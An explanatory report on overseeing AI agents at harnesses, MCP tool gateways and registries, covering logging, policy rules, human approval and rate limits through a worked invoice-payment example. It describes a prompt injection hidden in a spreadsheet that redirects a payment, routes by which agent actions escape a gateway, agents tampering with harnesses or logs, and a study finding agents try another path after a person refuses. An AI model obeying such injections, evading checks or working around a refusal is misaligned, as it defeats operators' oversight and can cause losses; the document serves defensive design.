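# Agent frameworks, tool gateways and registries as places to oversee AI agents

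## What lies between an AI model and its actions?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing towards a goal. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and, increasingly, move money. A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot do any of this directly. Other programs read its output, find the requests for action and carry them out. *How tool use works*, from the AI company Anthropic, tells developers who build on its Claude models that the model "never runs anything on its own."

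The programs between a model and its actions are ordinary software, so they can record, count and refuse requests. That makes them an obvious place to monitor agents and stop dangerous actions, since nobody has to understand or retrain the model to do it. How well this works depends on which programs an action passes through, who runs them, and whether the agent can get the same thing done another way.

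### One payment, step by step

An office agent at a small company might read a spreadsheet of unpaid invoices each week and pay the suppliers through a payment tool. The UK's AI Security Institute studied 177,436 publicly released agent tools in *How are AI Agents used?* and found that the number of programs that let agents make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

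The harness is the program that runs the agent. It sends text to the model, reads the model's requests and carries them out. Before the first invoice, the harness sends the model the user's instructions, the rows of the spreadsheet and a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts. The model receives the payment tool's listing and, later, its results, but never its code.

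For a bill of £1,840, the model then writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The harness puts the call into the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard by which agents find and call outside tools. Stripped to its essentials, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_supplier",
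    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "Harlow Paper",
      "invoice": "2081",
      "amount_pence": 184000,
      "account": "12-34-56 00112233"
    }
  }
}
```

No money has moved yet, because the call is still only a few lines of text in the harness's memory. The harness can drop it, check it against a list of permissions or show it to a person. If the harness allows the call, it passes it to an MCP client, a component inside the harness that communicates with one MCP server. The harness has a separate client for each server.

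The company may have placed a gateway between the client and the server. A gateway is a program that forwards, records, limits or refuses tool calls. MCP does not require one. Microsoft, which announced an open-source toolkit for use between client and server in 2026, points out that the protocol has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before it runs. The July 2026 version of the standard makes a gateway easier to build. According to the release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026), calls sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, the outer part of the message, so that a gateway can count or refuse calls to `pay_supplier` without opening the rest.

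The header does not include the amount or the account number by default. Under the tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification, a server's developer can mark individual arguments to be copied there, but only if they are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values. An amount in pence could therefore be copied, but not one written as a decimal number. A gateway that enforces a spending limit will often need to read the whole message.

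The next program is the MCP server, which offers one or more tools to agents through MCP. The payment server checks that the arguments fit the schema and sends an instruction to the bank. Some program must hold the bank's credentials, the secret that proves the company has authorised the payment. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, described in its *Scaling Managed Agents*, a separate proxy fetches the credentials from a vault and calls the outside service, so the harness never has them. Where the credentials are held matters for oversight, because a program that has them can make payments without going through the other programs.

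The bank moves the money and replies. The server wraps the reply in a result, with a flag for errors, and sends it back through the gateway and the client to the harness. The harness adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The result shows that the payment went through, so the model moves on to the next invoice. The loop normally ends when the model gives a final answer instead of calling another tool.

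Some of these programs receive more information than others. The harness has the instructions, the spreadsheet and every earlier result. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the harness (which the protocol calls the "host") keeps the full conversation and each server gets only the information it needs. Suppose a fraudster has slipped a line into the spreadsheet telling the agent that Harlow Paper has changed banks. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an agent reads and meant to redirect it. The payment server then receives a well-formed request to pay £1,840 to an unfamiliar account. A gateway could refuse the request because the account is not on an approved list. It could connect the payment with the fraudster's line only if the agent had also fetched the spreadsheet through that gateway, and the gateway had kept both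 and compared them.

### Actions that skip part of the path

Many actions do not pass through a gateway. When a Claude model requests a shell command, a file edit or a browser click, the developer's application executes it without needing an MCP client or server. Web searches and some code execution run on Anthropic's infrastructure, and the developer's application usually receives the record of what ran afterwards. Even MCP calls can stay off the network. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes remote servers from local ones, which run on the same machine as the harness and exchange messages with it directly. A gateway on the company's network will not receive those messages unless someone reroutes them.

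Coverage is the share of an agent's actions, or of the routes they can take, that pass through a check. General-purpose tools such as a shell, a code runner or a browser complicate coverage because each can do many unrelated things. An office agent with a browser could pay Harlow Paper through the bank's website, and the gateway in front of `pay_supplier` would not record the payment.

### How one protocol came to carry the calls

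Before MCP, developers wrote a separate connection for every pairing of an AI application with a data source or service. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 to replace these connections, with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). Its competitors adopted it within months. OpenAI added support in March 2025, first in its toolkit for building agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). Google adopted it for its Gemini models in April, which led Tech Newsday to ask whether MCP was now the de facto standard (*Google Adopts Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol*, 2025). In December, Google extended support to its own services (Bachman and Berenberg, *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services*, 2025).

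That same month Anthropic donated the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* put the number of active public servers at more than 10,000 and monthly downloads of the two main software kits at 97 million. By July 2026 the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across their main kits. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so these figures are a poor measure of how many agents exist, but they do show that a gateway built for this one format can handle calls from a great many agents.

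Developers began using MCP before its security rules were in place. According to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), the first version had no rules for establishing who was calling a server and what they were allowed to do, and the first set arrived in March 2025. Servers from before that date may still run on whatever their developers thought sufficient.

### Who runs which part

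The agent's owner chooses where the harness runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, typically run on the user's own computer. A company can also run a harness on its own servers or rent a harness. The model's provider runs a rented harness and logs every model call, tool call and result, as Anthropic explains for its own service in *The evolution of agentic surfaces*.

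Many developers build their harness from an agent framework, a software library or platform for building harnesses and coordinating several agents. Well-known examples include LangChain, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* says that the framework helps people write the agent, while the harness runs it. The distinction is often unclear in practice, but it matters for oversight. A framework's makers can ship a check that thousands of agents then have by default. However, they do not usually run those agents, and developers can often remove a check they find annoying.

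Most gateways belong to the organisation whose agents they control, or to a cloud company that runs them for it. MCP servers vary more in who runs them and where. Sentry, a company that sells error-monitoring software, runs a server for its own product on its own platform. A server that gives an agent access to files probably runs on the user's laptop. Microsoft warns that anyone can host an MCP server, and an agent's owner may know very little about the host.

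A registry is a public or private catalogue where people find and install tools, plugins or skills. The MCP project has an official, community-run registry of servers, and a company can keep a private one that lists what its staff may use. Tool calls do not pass through a registry. The registry affects which payment tool the office agent has, but that choice is made before the agent pays an invoice.

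Skills are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tell an agent how to do a task, such as handling a company's overdue invoices. Anyone can write one, and the harness loads it into the text that the model reads. According to *Demystifying Agent Harness*, a post by the blogger softwareguru, tools connect the model to the outside world, and skills teach it how and when to use them. A tool gateway therefore receives the payment requests that a bad skill leads to, but it may not receive the skill itself.

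### Logging, limiting and blocking

Oversight at these layers consists of logging, limiting and blocking calls. A log records which agent made a call, with what arguments, when, and what came back. It does not stop a wrong payment, but an accountant can use it to find one. A rate limit caps the number of calls, or the amount of money, in a given period. A limit of twenty payments an hour would still let the first wrong payment through, but it would prevent an agent from making two hundred in that hour. Blocking means refusing a call before it takes effect, and a milder version holds the call until a person approves it. Limiting and blocking need an enforcement point, where a program compares the action with a policy before the action takes effect. Policies can be anything from a short list of account numbers to rules in a specialised language.

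The MCP specification divides these duties between servers and clients. It requires servers to limit the rate of calls and control access. It recommends that clients keep logs, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the user what they are about to send, and that a person always be able to deny a call. The strictest duties therefore fall on servers, which anyone may run and which have the least context. The specification cannot enforce either the requirements or the recommendations.

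Model-level safeguards, the main alternative, are protections in the model or its provider's service. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests and running separate programs, called classifiers, that scan inputs and outputs for signs of misuse. A good model might flag the new bank details in the spreadsheet as a likely fraud and ask about them. The gateway only checks the payment against its approved list, so it would block the payment whether or not the model flagged the details, even if Harlow Paper really had changed banks.

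A written instruction never to pay an unlisted account is not an enforcement point, because compliance depends on the model itself. Microsoft tested agents that had only instructions of this kind on 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and reported a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The test was small and Microsoft has a toolkit to promote, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the true rate is unlikely to be zero.

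### The reference monitor

Computer security had a test for this sort of check long before there were AI agents. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs. An agent fits that description fairly well, because it has legitimate access, can often write and run code, and may be following instructions in text that a stranger has hidden.

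Anderson's proposal was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- Every action passes through it. If the system suspends the check for some programs, Anderson reasoned, those programs have become part of the security machinery and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
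- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works in all cases.

The computers of the day failed. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check switched off, even when doing work for a user. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. People hired to break in had repeatedly succeeded.

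Later questions about coverage, evasion and failure all apply Anderson's test, which the office agent can illustrate. Suppose its gateway refuses any payment over £5,000 or to an account outside the approved list. These two rules are easy to read and test, though the software around them may not be. A harness is harder to verify because it does far more. Anthropic also expects its own harnesses to keep changing as models improve, so a thorough test would soon be out of date.

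Whether an agent can tamper with a check depends largely on where the check runs. If the harness shares a machine with the agent's shell, a command from the agent might be able to edit the harness's settings. Anthropic's hosted service originally kept the harness, the credentials and the code that Claude wrote in a single container, an isolated environment on a server. A prompt injection could reach the access tokens just by getting Claude to read its own surroundings. Anthropic has since moved the tokens out of Claude's reach.

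The requirement that every action pass through the check is probably the hardest to meet, because of that browser. A common remedy is forced egress, a network rule that blocks all outgoing connections except those through an approved gateway. Another is to restrict what users can do. Anderson thought that even on the weak machines of 1972, a database query system could be made reasonably secure if its users could only run queries and not do general programming, though he still worried about trap doors left by whoever built it. An agent that can only read one spreadsheet and call `pay_supplier` is close to that query system. Giving an agent a shell lets it do general programming, which is close to the case the panel feared.

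A gateway that passed the test would still let some bad payments through. A reference monitor checks whether an action is allowed, and the rules may well allow paying Harlow Paper twice for the same invoice. Anderson also assumed that the system could reliably identify its users, which for a gateway means identifying which agent is calling and on whose behalf.

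## What can be seen and recorded from these layers?

The company that runs an agent can record the details of each call the agent makes. A business that serves many such companies can count calls across all of them, though it knows less about what each call was for. Anyone can read a public registry, which lists tools but gives only rough clues about who uses them.

### An operator's own log

Suppose the fraudster's line in the spreadsheet has worked. The office agent tries to send Harlow Paper's £1,840 to the new account, and the gateway refuses because the account is not on the approved list. A useful record of that call might look like this:

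```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-06T09:14:22Z",
  "trace_id": "4f1c2a9e7b3d48560c9e1a7f52d8b364",
  "step_id": "9a3e5c71d2f80b46",
  "agent": "invoice-agent 3.2",
  "user": "j.okafor",
  "tool": "pay_supplier",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": "Harlow Paper",
    "invoice": "2081",
    "amount_pence": 184000,
    "account": "65-43-21 99887766"
  },
  "decision": "refused",
  "policy": "payments-v7, rule 2: account not on list",
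  "result": null
}
```

Every step of that week's invoice run has the same trace identifier, so an accountant can look up what the agent did before and after. The policy version matters because someone may change the approved list the next day. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, proposes a similar entry that also identifies the agent's current plan and the permission token it used. An investigator could then search for every call that used a particular token after the plan changed.

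The MCP message includes the tool and its arguments. The agent's identity is harder to establish. MCP has a field for the client's name and version, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that senders fill it in themselves, that the protocol does not verify it, and that nobody should rely on it for security decisions. The gateway has to take the agent's identity from a credential it can check. The user's name must come from the harness or from the login the user used to authorise the agent.

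Linking the steps also takes some cooperation from the harness. Before July 2026, a remote server using the Model Context Protocol could issue a session number that every later call had to carry. The new version of the protocol drops sessions so that any copy of a server can handle any call. It also standardizes the field names for trace identifiers. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, a trace that starts in the harness can now follow a call through the client and the server to whatever the server calls next. However, these fields are optional and filled in by the sender. If a harness leaves them out, the gateway has to group calls by credential and time, which makes it hard to tell jobs apart when one agent runs several at once.

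### A shared format that omits the amount

The trace fields follow the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for records of how software runs. MCP's maintainers now recommend OpenTelemetry over the protocol's own logging feature, which they are phasing out.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a record for each tool execution. It recommends including the tool's name and an identifier for the call, and it requires an error type if the call fails. Arguments and results are optional, and both carry a warning that they may contain sensitive information. Without them, the record can still help an engineer work out why an agent is slow, but an accountant could see only that `pay_supplier` ran at 9:14, not how much it paid or to whom. The format also has no field for a policy decision, so operators who want to record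 one must add their own.

A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, has fields for the agent's name, version and identifier, and for the conversation it is part of. These identify the software that ran. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that an auditor has other questions, such as who authorised the agent and under what constraints. TinyFish is a vendor writing in its own newsletter, but the published lists of fields support its point.

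The format is also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its AI and MCP conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still labels the AI conventions "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August. Field names may therefore change. When two programs use different names for the same thing, the dashboard usually shows zeros and no error message.

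### What the operator's log leaves out

The record of the refused payment contains the new account number but not the agent's reason for using it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions, but a gateway receives none of this. An investigator with the harness's log could probably find the fraudster's line, along with whatever reasoning the model's provider passes on. That reasoning is the model's own account of its choice and may be incomplete or wrong.

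Actions that take another route, such as the bank's website, are missing from a gateway's log as well.

Chains of agents make it harder to tell which person an action was for. The office agent might hand the invoice to a second agent that specialises in payments, and the payment server would then deal only with the second agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every hand-off leave a record of the calling agent, the receiving agent, the permissions used and the outcome, with identifiers for the overall job and the preceding step. An investigator can follow those identifiers back to the first agent. But the suggested record has no field for a person, so someone has to record separately who started the job. If the first agent belongs to another company, that information is in the other company's log.

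The Singapore document gives the task of keeping these trails coherent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that divides work among agents. When two companies' agents interact directly, it is not obvious who that operator is.

### Protecting the log

An attacker who takes over an agent may try to erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agent systems themselves cannot tamper with. The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones.

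Hash chaining makes changes to a log detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone edits the refused payment to read "allowed", its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

An attacker who controls the whole log could still recompute every later fingerprint. The operator can make this detectable by regularly storing the latest fingerprint with an outside party, since a rewritten chain will not match it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain for this.

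None of this helps if the entry was false when the program wrote it, or if the program never wrote one. An agent that controls its own harness could log a different account number from the one it used. A gateway on a separate machine keeps a more reliable record of the calls that pass through it.

Checking and recording an agent's actions adds little delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check an action before it ran and write a tamper-evident record. A model typically takes seconds to produce its next request, so few users would notice. The paper also reports 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects and concludes that even the basic conditions for a trustworthy log are often missing. In experiments, the researchers recovered some of the information about who was responsible after the ordinary logs were gone.

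Privacy is the more awkward problem. A complete log may hold the whole task, the model's intermediate reasoning, personal data that the agent looked up and details of its access tokens, all of which would be valuable to a thief. The office agent's log would include the bank details of every supplier, some of whom may be sole traders. By default, OpenTelemetry records none of the instructions, inputs or outputs. For live systems that handle sensitive data, it suggests keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the log. This suits payments fairly well, because the accountant can look up the account number but the engineer debugging the agent cannot. The operator still has to set this up, and if it keeps the default, its log will have no account numbers to check after a fraud.

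### Companies that handle many customers' calls

A model's provider can examine requests from all its customers. The model generates every tool call, including the shell commands and browser clicks that never reach a gateway, so the provider can see more of what each agent does than any tool server can. It cannot see agents that run on a competitor's model, or on a downloaded model on the customer's own hardware.

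Anthropic has published figures on individual tool calls by thousands of customers of its developer service. Cosmic, a software company, summarises them in a blog post. Software engineering accounted for 49.7% of the calls, back-office automation for 9.1%, and finance and accounting for 4.0%. Anthropic found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

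The last two figures are inferences. A person at the office agent's company might approve each payment in the company's own software, and Anthropic would have no direct record of it. A 0.8% share of irreversible calls is also less reassuring at scale, because it means 8,000 in every million.

The operator of a popular MCP server sees different data. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, runs a server through which customers' agents read and change data in its products. In a promotional post, it reports more than five million tool calls every working day, nearly a third of which write data, and over a million monthly users, 44% of whom are not on software teams. The totals are probably sound, because a company can easily count calls to its own server. Atlassian doesn't say how many calls it refused or found suspicious, which would be more useful for oversight.

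Atlassian receives calls from Claude, Cursor and other agents, but only calls to its own products. If an agent reads an invoice in Jira and then pays it through a bank's server, Atlassian can record the reading but not the payment. A full account of that job would need records from several companies, which have commercial and privacy reasons not to pool them.

### Public registries

Outsiders without access to anyone's logs can still count published tools. Merlin Stein did this in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study of agent tools, which covers November 2024 to February 2026. He searched GitHub, where most developers publish their code, and added servers from Smithery, a large registry. Removing duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had starred and entries that were not servers cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 MCP servers, which offer 177,436 tools. The tool descriptions come from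 the servers' documentation, which does not always match what the code does.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending money. It also labelled each server as general-purpose or not. Human labellers agreed with the model 81% of the time on the kind of tool and 72% on generality, so the general-purpose figures are less reliable.

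Stein estimated use from download counts on NPM and PyPI, the main sites for downloading JavaScript and Python packages. The counts cover 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth.

| Measure | Start of period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
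| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Most of the shift towards action came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. Action capabilities were involved in 94% of general-purpose downloads, so the most consequential tools are often general-purpose ones. Software development accounts for 67% of published tools and 90% of downloads, but high-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than expected from the overall pattern.

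To get the 65% figure, Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a server with ten action tools adds ten uses even if the agent only ever calls one. Atlassian counted actual calls and found that less than a third were writes. The two measures cover different tools and Stein's definition of action is broader, but the gap suggests that an agent may read many times for each change it makes. Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. On NPM, 13 servers account for 79.3% of downloads, so misclassifying one or two of them could change the trend. This concentration would help a regulator, who could cover most of the downloads by examining a few dozen servers by hand.

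Download counts don't measure how often tools are called. They don't rise when a user switches on a ready-made connector in Claude's app, and remote servers need no download. The counts also leave out companies' private tools, which may include some of the most sensitive ones. Stein thinks the figures may mostly indicate which tools developers are trying out.

General-purpose tools weaken the method further. A server called `metatrader-mcp-server` is plainly for financial trading, but an agent could use a browser for trading, shopping or reading the news. Stein expects tool counts to become less informative as browsers and code runners spread, and suggests tracking published skills instead, since a skill describes a particular job. He also warns that the method will stop working if agents build their own tools as they need them.

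A larger census confirms the scale of public tool-building. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the Canadian AI company Cohere, collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 server listings in seven directories in May 2026. That is almost four times Stein's total from three months earlier, but the difference doesn't measure growth, because Cohere searched more directories and Stein left out GitHub projects without a star.

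Cohere found that only 2.6% of the tools could carry out a whole task from a US government database of occupations without a person coordinating the steps. Many of the rest handle small parts of familiar work, and others let agents register, find one another or manage sessions. A regulator reading such a list will find few tools that are alarming in isolation. The concern is how an agent combines them, which a registry does not record. Cohere, too, stresses that it measured the supply of tools, and that companies' unpublished servers are probably weighted towards back-office work such as paying invoices.

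Registries do show new kinds of tools early. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own apps in April and August 2025. A server for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared in January 2025, and the official version followed in April. Stein reports that interviews and surveys of regulated companies run months or years behind and had not yet picked up agents' wallets.

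The Bank of England is working with AISI on this kind of monitoring. Financial regulators worry that agents will move money through cryptocurrencies, where oversight is weaker, or that many agents will withdraw deposits at the same time. The Bank cannot judge how likely either is from the growth in payment servers, but that growth can help it decide which companies to interview and whose usage data to request. Stein's list of what to monitor next begins with agents' share of all transactions, which the Bank would have to get from the companies that process the payments.

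## How does a check allow, limit or block an action?

A gateway or harness can stop a wrong payment, rather than just log it, only if it decides what to do with the call before passing it on. It can identify the agent and its user, hide the tools they may not use, test the arguments against rules, ask a person for approval if the rules require it, count the call against a limit and inspect the result. The order varies, and few products do all of this.

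Two designs cover most of these steps. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out a reference architecture for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many servers. The architecture combines existing components, and the paper includes sample policies but reports no measurements. The other design is Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026. Neither design relies on the model to resist manipulation. Podala Narasimha assumes that after a successful prompt injection, the attacker chooses every tool call and its arguments.

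### Identifying the caller and hiding tools

The gateway has to identify the user as well as the agent, because an agent that acts only on its own permissions might do things for its user that the user isn't allowed to do directly. For example, a clerk who is allowed to read invoices but not pay them could ask the office agent to pay one. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway swaps the user's login token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. The tool server then allows only actions that both are permitted to take, so the clerk's request fails however the clerk words it.

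Red Hat, a software company, described a working version in December 2025. In its example, a developer, Alice, has an agent that reaches three MCP servers through one gateway. When the agent asks for a list of tools, the gateway looks up Alice's permissions and puts them in a signed header. The component that assembles the list checks the signature and returns only the four tools she may use. When the agent calls one of them, the gateway checks her permission again. It also replaces her token with a credential meant for that server, because a malicious server could use her original token to access the other servers.

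A gateway can also hide tools according to the task. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, note that OpenClaw offers an agent at least 15 tools even when it only has to summarise a document. Their system, AgentWarden, cut the list to four for that task. It also put the other tools on a deny list, since an agent might still try to call a tool it had not been shown. They trained a policy to choose the list for each kind of task, but in production testing it offered only memory search, whatever the task. The system now detects this failure and falls back on fixed defaults.

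### A policy for the invoice agent

A policy engine is a program that takes a structured description of a request and returns a decision under written rules. Two common ones are Cedar and Open Policy Agent, whose rule language is called Rego. The gateway sends the engine the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and some facts about the session. In plain language, the office agent's rules might look like this:

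```text
policy payments-v7
for invoice-agent, working for accounts staff

read_invoices    allow

pay_supplier     1. refuse if the amount is over £5,000
                 2. refuse if the account is not on the approved list
                 3. refuse if the company has already paid this invoice
                 4. ask a person if the amount is over £1,000
                 5. otherwise allow
                 limit: 10 at once, then 1 a minute

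any other tool   hide and refuse
any error        refuse
```

The engine goes through the numbered rules and stops at the first one that applies. Harlow Paper's genuine bill for £1,840 gets as far as rule 4 and waits for a person. The fraudster's version stops at rule 2. Rule 3 works only if some program keeps a record of past payments. Rule 2 would still let the agent pay Harlow Paper's bill into another approved supplier's account. A stricter rule would compare the account with the one on file for the supplier named on the bill.

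Rules need to cover a tool's arguments because its name often reveals little about the harm it can do. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program run. Going from five copies to eight is routine, but going to zero switches the service off. The sample policy blocks any change to zero and refers other changes to live systems to a person.

The same architecture separates tools that read, tools that propose changes and tools that make them. An agent may read and propose freely, even on live systems, because a person reviews each proposal before it takes effect. The office agent could also prepare a batch of payments for an accountant to release.

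Microsoft's toolkit accepts rules written in Rego, Cedar or YAML. In June 2026 Microsoft added the Agent Control Specification, which lets one policy work across different agent frameworks. The specification defines eight points, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown, at which the policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. The policy can take an earlier call into account, such as the agent having just read a confidential file, only if the harness passes it that information.

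Developers can easily forget the last two lines of the invoice policy. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, if a developer installs the toolkit but loads no policies, it allows every action by default, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". For live systems, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that refuses any action no rule explicitly allows.

### Fixed rules and model-based judges

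Fixed rules take almost no time to check. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) gives a median of about 0.005 milliseconds for one rule and 0.019 for a hundred. Adding trust checks and a tamper-evident log brought the total to 0.069 milliseconds. These tests ran inside one program with no network. For agents that message each other across machines, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds.

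However, a fixed rule catches only what its author thought of. An AI model can judge each call instead. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, measured both methods in a gateway built into an experimental operating system. The fixed checks and logging took 11.3 microseconds per call. The model check, which asks a small language model whether the action is dangerous and measures how likely the model is to answer yes, took 358 milliseconds, about 30,000 times as long. Because the gateway ran the model checks one at a time, it could handle fewer than three calls a second.

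Son's test set had 101 calls, 37 of them dangerous. The fixed checks alone caught 10 of the 37, and adding the model raised that to 30. Going by the published scores, the gateway wrongly blocked nine of the 64 harmless calls either way, so the model added delay but did not increase false alarms. In an earlier run, the model caught a command to overwrite the main disk with zeros, which matched none of the suspicious patterns, but let through a command that hid all the files in a website's folder by renaming them.

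Son labelled the test calls and wrote the rules, which had to suit every kind of agent. The task is easier for a narrow policy such as `payments-v7`, which only has to compare an account number with a list rather than recognise danger in general.

AgentWarden uses the two methods in sequence. Its router applies fixed rules in about 0.1 milliseconds, then passes most of the remaining calls to a small fine-tuned model. This second stage takes about 800 milliseconds according to one part of the paper and 2,094 according to another. In a trial of 500 tasks, the rules blocked all 78 attempts to run a shell command or start another agent. The model wrongly blocked about 22 harmless file writes. Sidik and Rokach attribute these errors to the model's training set of 273 examples, 95% of which were calls that should be blocked.

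The router did much worse on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which hidden instructions are meant to redirect an agent during ordinary office tasks. Attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. The instructions arrive in emails and files, which the router does not inspect. If the attack then uses an everyday tool such as a bank transfer, the router will probably miss it because it checks mainly for shell commands.

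### Asking a person

When a rule calls for a human decision, Podala Narasimha's gateway holds the call and shows the reviewer who asked for it, why, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The approval expires, and it covers only that call because the gateway stores a hash of the tool and its arguments with it. If the agent later changes an argument, such as an account number, the hash no longer matches and the approval is no longer valid.

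*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) explains that an approval offers protection only if a hijacked agent cannot produce it and it applies to the exact action that runs. Anyone who can write in the agent's chat can answer a "reply yes to continue" message. If the agent writes the text of the request, a person might approve "Pay Harlow Paper's overdue bill" without learning that the money will go to a new account.

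Even a well-designed permission prompt works only if someone reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands they approve are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that they read plans more carefully or that plans need changing more often.

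Anthropic tested attention more directly. It hired 1,053 people for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's model-based classifier, which checks calls in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The participants also weren't working on their own projects, and people might do better when their own files are at risk.

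Tired users also remove the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, does not show what the script will do.

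A long run of approvals is poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. The study also found that agents look for another path after a refusal. That helps when the agent finds a safer way to do the job, but not when the person objected to the job itself. For example, an accountant who refuses a payment to an unknown account does not want the agent to try making it through the bank's website. Claude Code goes back to manual approval prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which at least gives a person the chance to stop the agent.

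The evidence favours asking rarely and showing the details that matter. With a threshold of £1,000, the accountant might see a few prompts a week, each clearly showing the account number.

### Limiting the rate

Gateways often limit calls with a token bucket. The tokens here are simple counters and have nothing to do with login tokens. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens. Each action uses one, and new tokens arrive at a rate *r* until the bucket is full. When it is empty, the gateway refuses further calls or makes them wait. An agent can spend only the tokens it starts with and those that arrive later, so in any period of length *t* the number of actions is at most

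*b* + *rt*

In the invoice policy, *b* is 10 and *r* is one per minute, so at most 10 + (1 × 60) = 70 payments can go through in an hour.

If no single action can do more than *h* of damage, the total damage is at most *h*(*b* + *rt*). The invoice policy lets payments of up to £1,000 through without approval, so a hijacked agent could send at most £70,000 in an hour without involving a person, and only to approved accounts. That is still a lot for a small company. With a dozen invoices a week, the company could add a token once an hour instead of once a minute, which would lower the limit to 11 payments, or £11,000, in an hour.

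A token bucket gives little protection against a single irreversible act. The bucket must hold at least one token for the agent to work, and a command that deletes a database uses one token, the same as a harmless command. A slower refill only delays a second deletion. Son gives the example of a limit of one shell command a second, which allows about 3,600 an hour. That would stop an agent from flooding the machine, but for rare and damaging actions the operator needs a rule or a person to check them.

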